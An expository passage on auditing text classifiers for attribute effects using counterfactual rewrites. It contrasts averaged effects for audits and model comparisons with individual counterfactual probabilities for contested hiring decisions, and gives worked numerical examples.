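An auditor needs at least two counterfactuals for each text to separate the attribute's effect on the score from the effect of the wording. Suppose measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 across a collection, and scores for repeated rewrites of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the wording noise is independent of the true effects, the variances add, so the true effects have a standard deviation of √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4. Most of the variance in measured effects then comes from real differences between texts. If the rewrites also had a standard deviation of 0.5, there would be no evidence that the attribute affects some texts more than others.

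Even the exact expected effect for one text may not be enough to tell whether a decision would have been different. In the earlier example with a mediating attribute, suppose the food had been bad. There is a three in four chance that the diner would still have liked the decor, and the lobster review would score 2.1 stars. There is a one in four chance that the diner would have disliked the decor too, and the review would score 1.3. The expected score is 1.9, which is below the threshold for a website that flags every review under two stars, but the review would have a three in four chance of not being flagged.

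Bjøru and colleagues therefore explain a single prediction by giving the probability that the classifier would have decided differently if the attribute had been different, which is 25% in this example. Their method holds the input's unexplained features fixed, so the probability reflects only how the other attributes might respond. They demonstrated it on celebrity photographs edited with an image generator, but did not test it on text. For two people whom a classifier had labelled as young, adding glasses changed neither prediction, while grey hair changed the prediction for the man.

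The figure of one diner in four is an average over diners. A particular diner might always judge the decor more harshly because of a bad meal, or never do so. To calculate the probability for one person, Bjøru and colleagues require a causal model that specifies how each attribute responds to the others for every value of the unobserved factors. They note that no amount of data can fully reveal these rules, so the rules must partly come from knowledge of the subject. With only the causal graph and suitable data, an auditor can calculate an interval for the individual probability. If the model contains only the probabilities of each attribute given its causes, it supports averages under an intervention but not individual counterfactuals.

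This obstacle disappears when the other attributes stay fixed, as in a direct effect, but the auditor still needs several rewrites that change only the studied attribute.

### Audits, model comparisons and contested decisions

Abraham and colleagues score individual effects because they think the central question is what caused a model's output for an actual input. A rejected job applicant would ask that question. A regulator deciding whether to allow a hiring classifier has to consider thousands of future applicants whose texts do not exist yet, so an average over a representative sample is more useful for that decision than an exact account of one case.

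An audit needs texts from the population that the classifier will serve, adjustment for confounding attributes, and a signed mean effect with a confidence interval. Moderate random errors in the individual counterfactuals do little harm to this estimate, but systematic errors can bias it. The auditor should also report effects for important subgroups and the share of decisions that change in each direction, because the mean can be zero even when unequal treatment is widespread.

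Comparing models requires the same texts and the same counterfactuals for each one, so that differences between the texts don't affect the ranking. The ranking can also depend on how the effects are averaged. Suppose model A lowers every woman's score by 0.05, while model B has no overall tendency but changes scores by 0.1 in random directions whenever the wording changes. B looks more biased by mean absolute effect (0.1 versus 0.05), but A looks more biased by mean signed effect (−0.05 versus 0). B's instability may be a good reason to reject it, but it would show up just as well with paraphrases that leave gender unchanged.

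A person contesting a decision needs counterfactuals of their own text, including ones that may change attributes the person could never alter. Bjøru and colleagues distinguish these counterfactuals from advice on how to get a different result next time, which has to be limited to things the person can change. For a contested rejection, the evidence should consist of several counterfactual applications with the score and decision for each, paraphrases for comparison, and joint changes in case two reasons were each enough for the rejection. An employer cannot rebut such evidence with an average effect of zero, and an applicant cannot prove their case with an average effect of −0.08, which could mean that the classifier penalised one woman in ten heavily and that gender had no effect on the rest.

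The average is useful when the evidence about one text is weak. Suppose the average effect of gender is −0.1, the true individual effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one rewrite of an application gives an estimate of −0.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate gives the rewrite a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, so the estimated effect is −0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.18. With ten independent rewrites that average −0.5, the weight rises to 0.71 and the estimate becomes −0.39. This calculation assumes that the applicant belongs to the population used to compute the average. An applicant with an unusual career could reasonably dispute that, and more rewrites of their own application would be better evidence.
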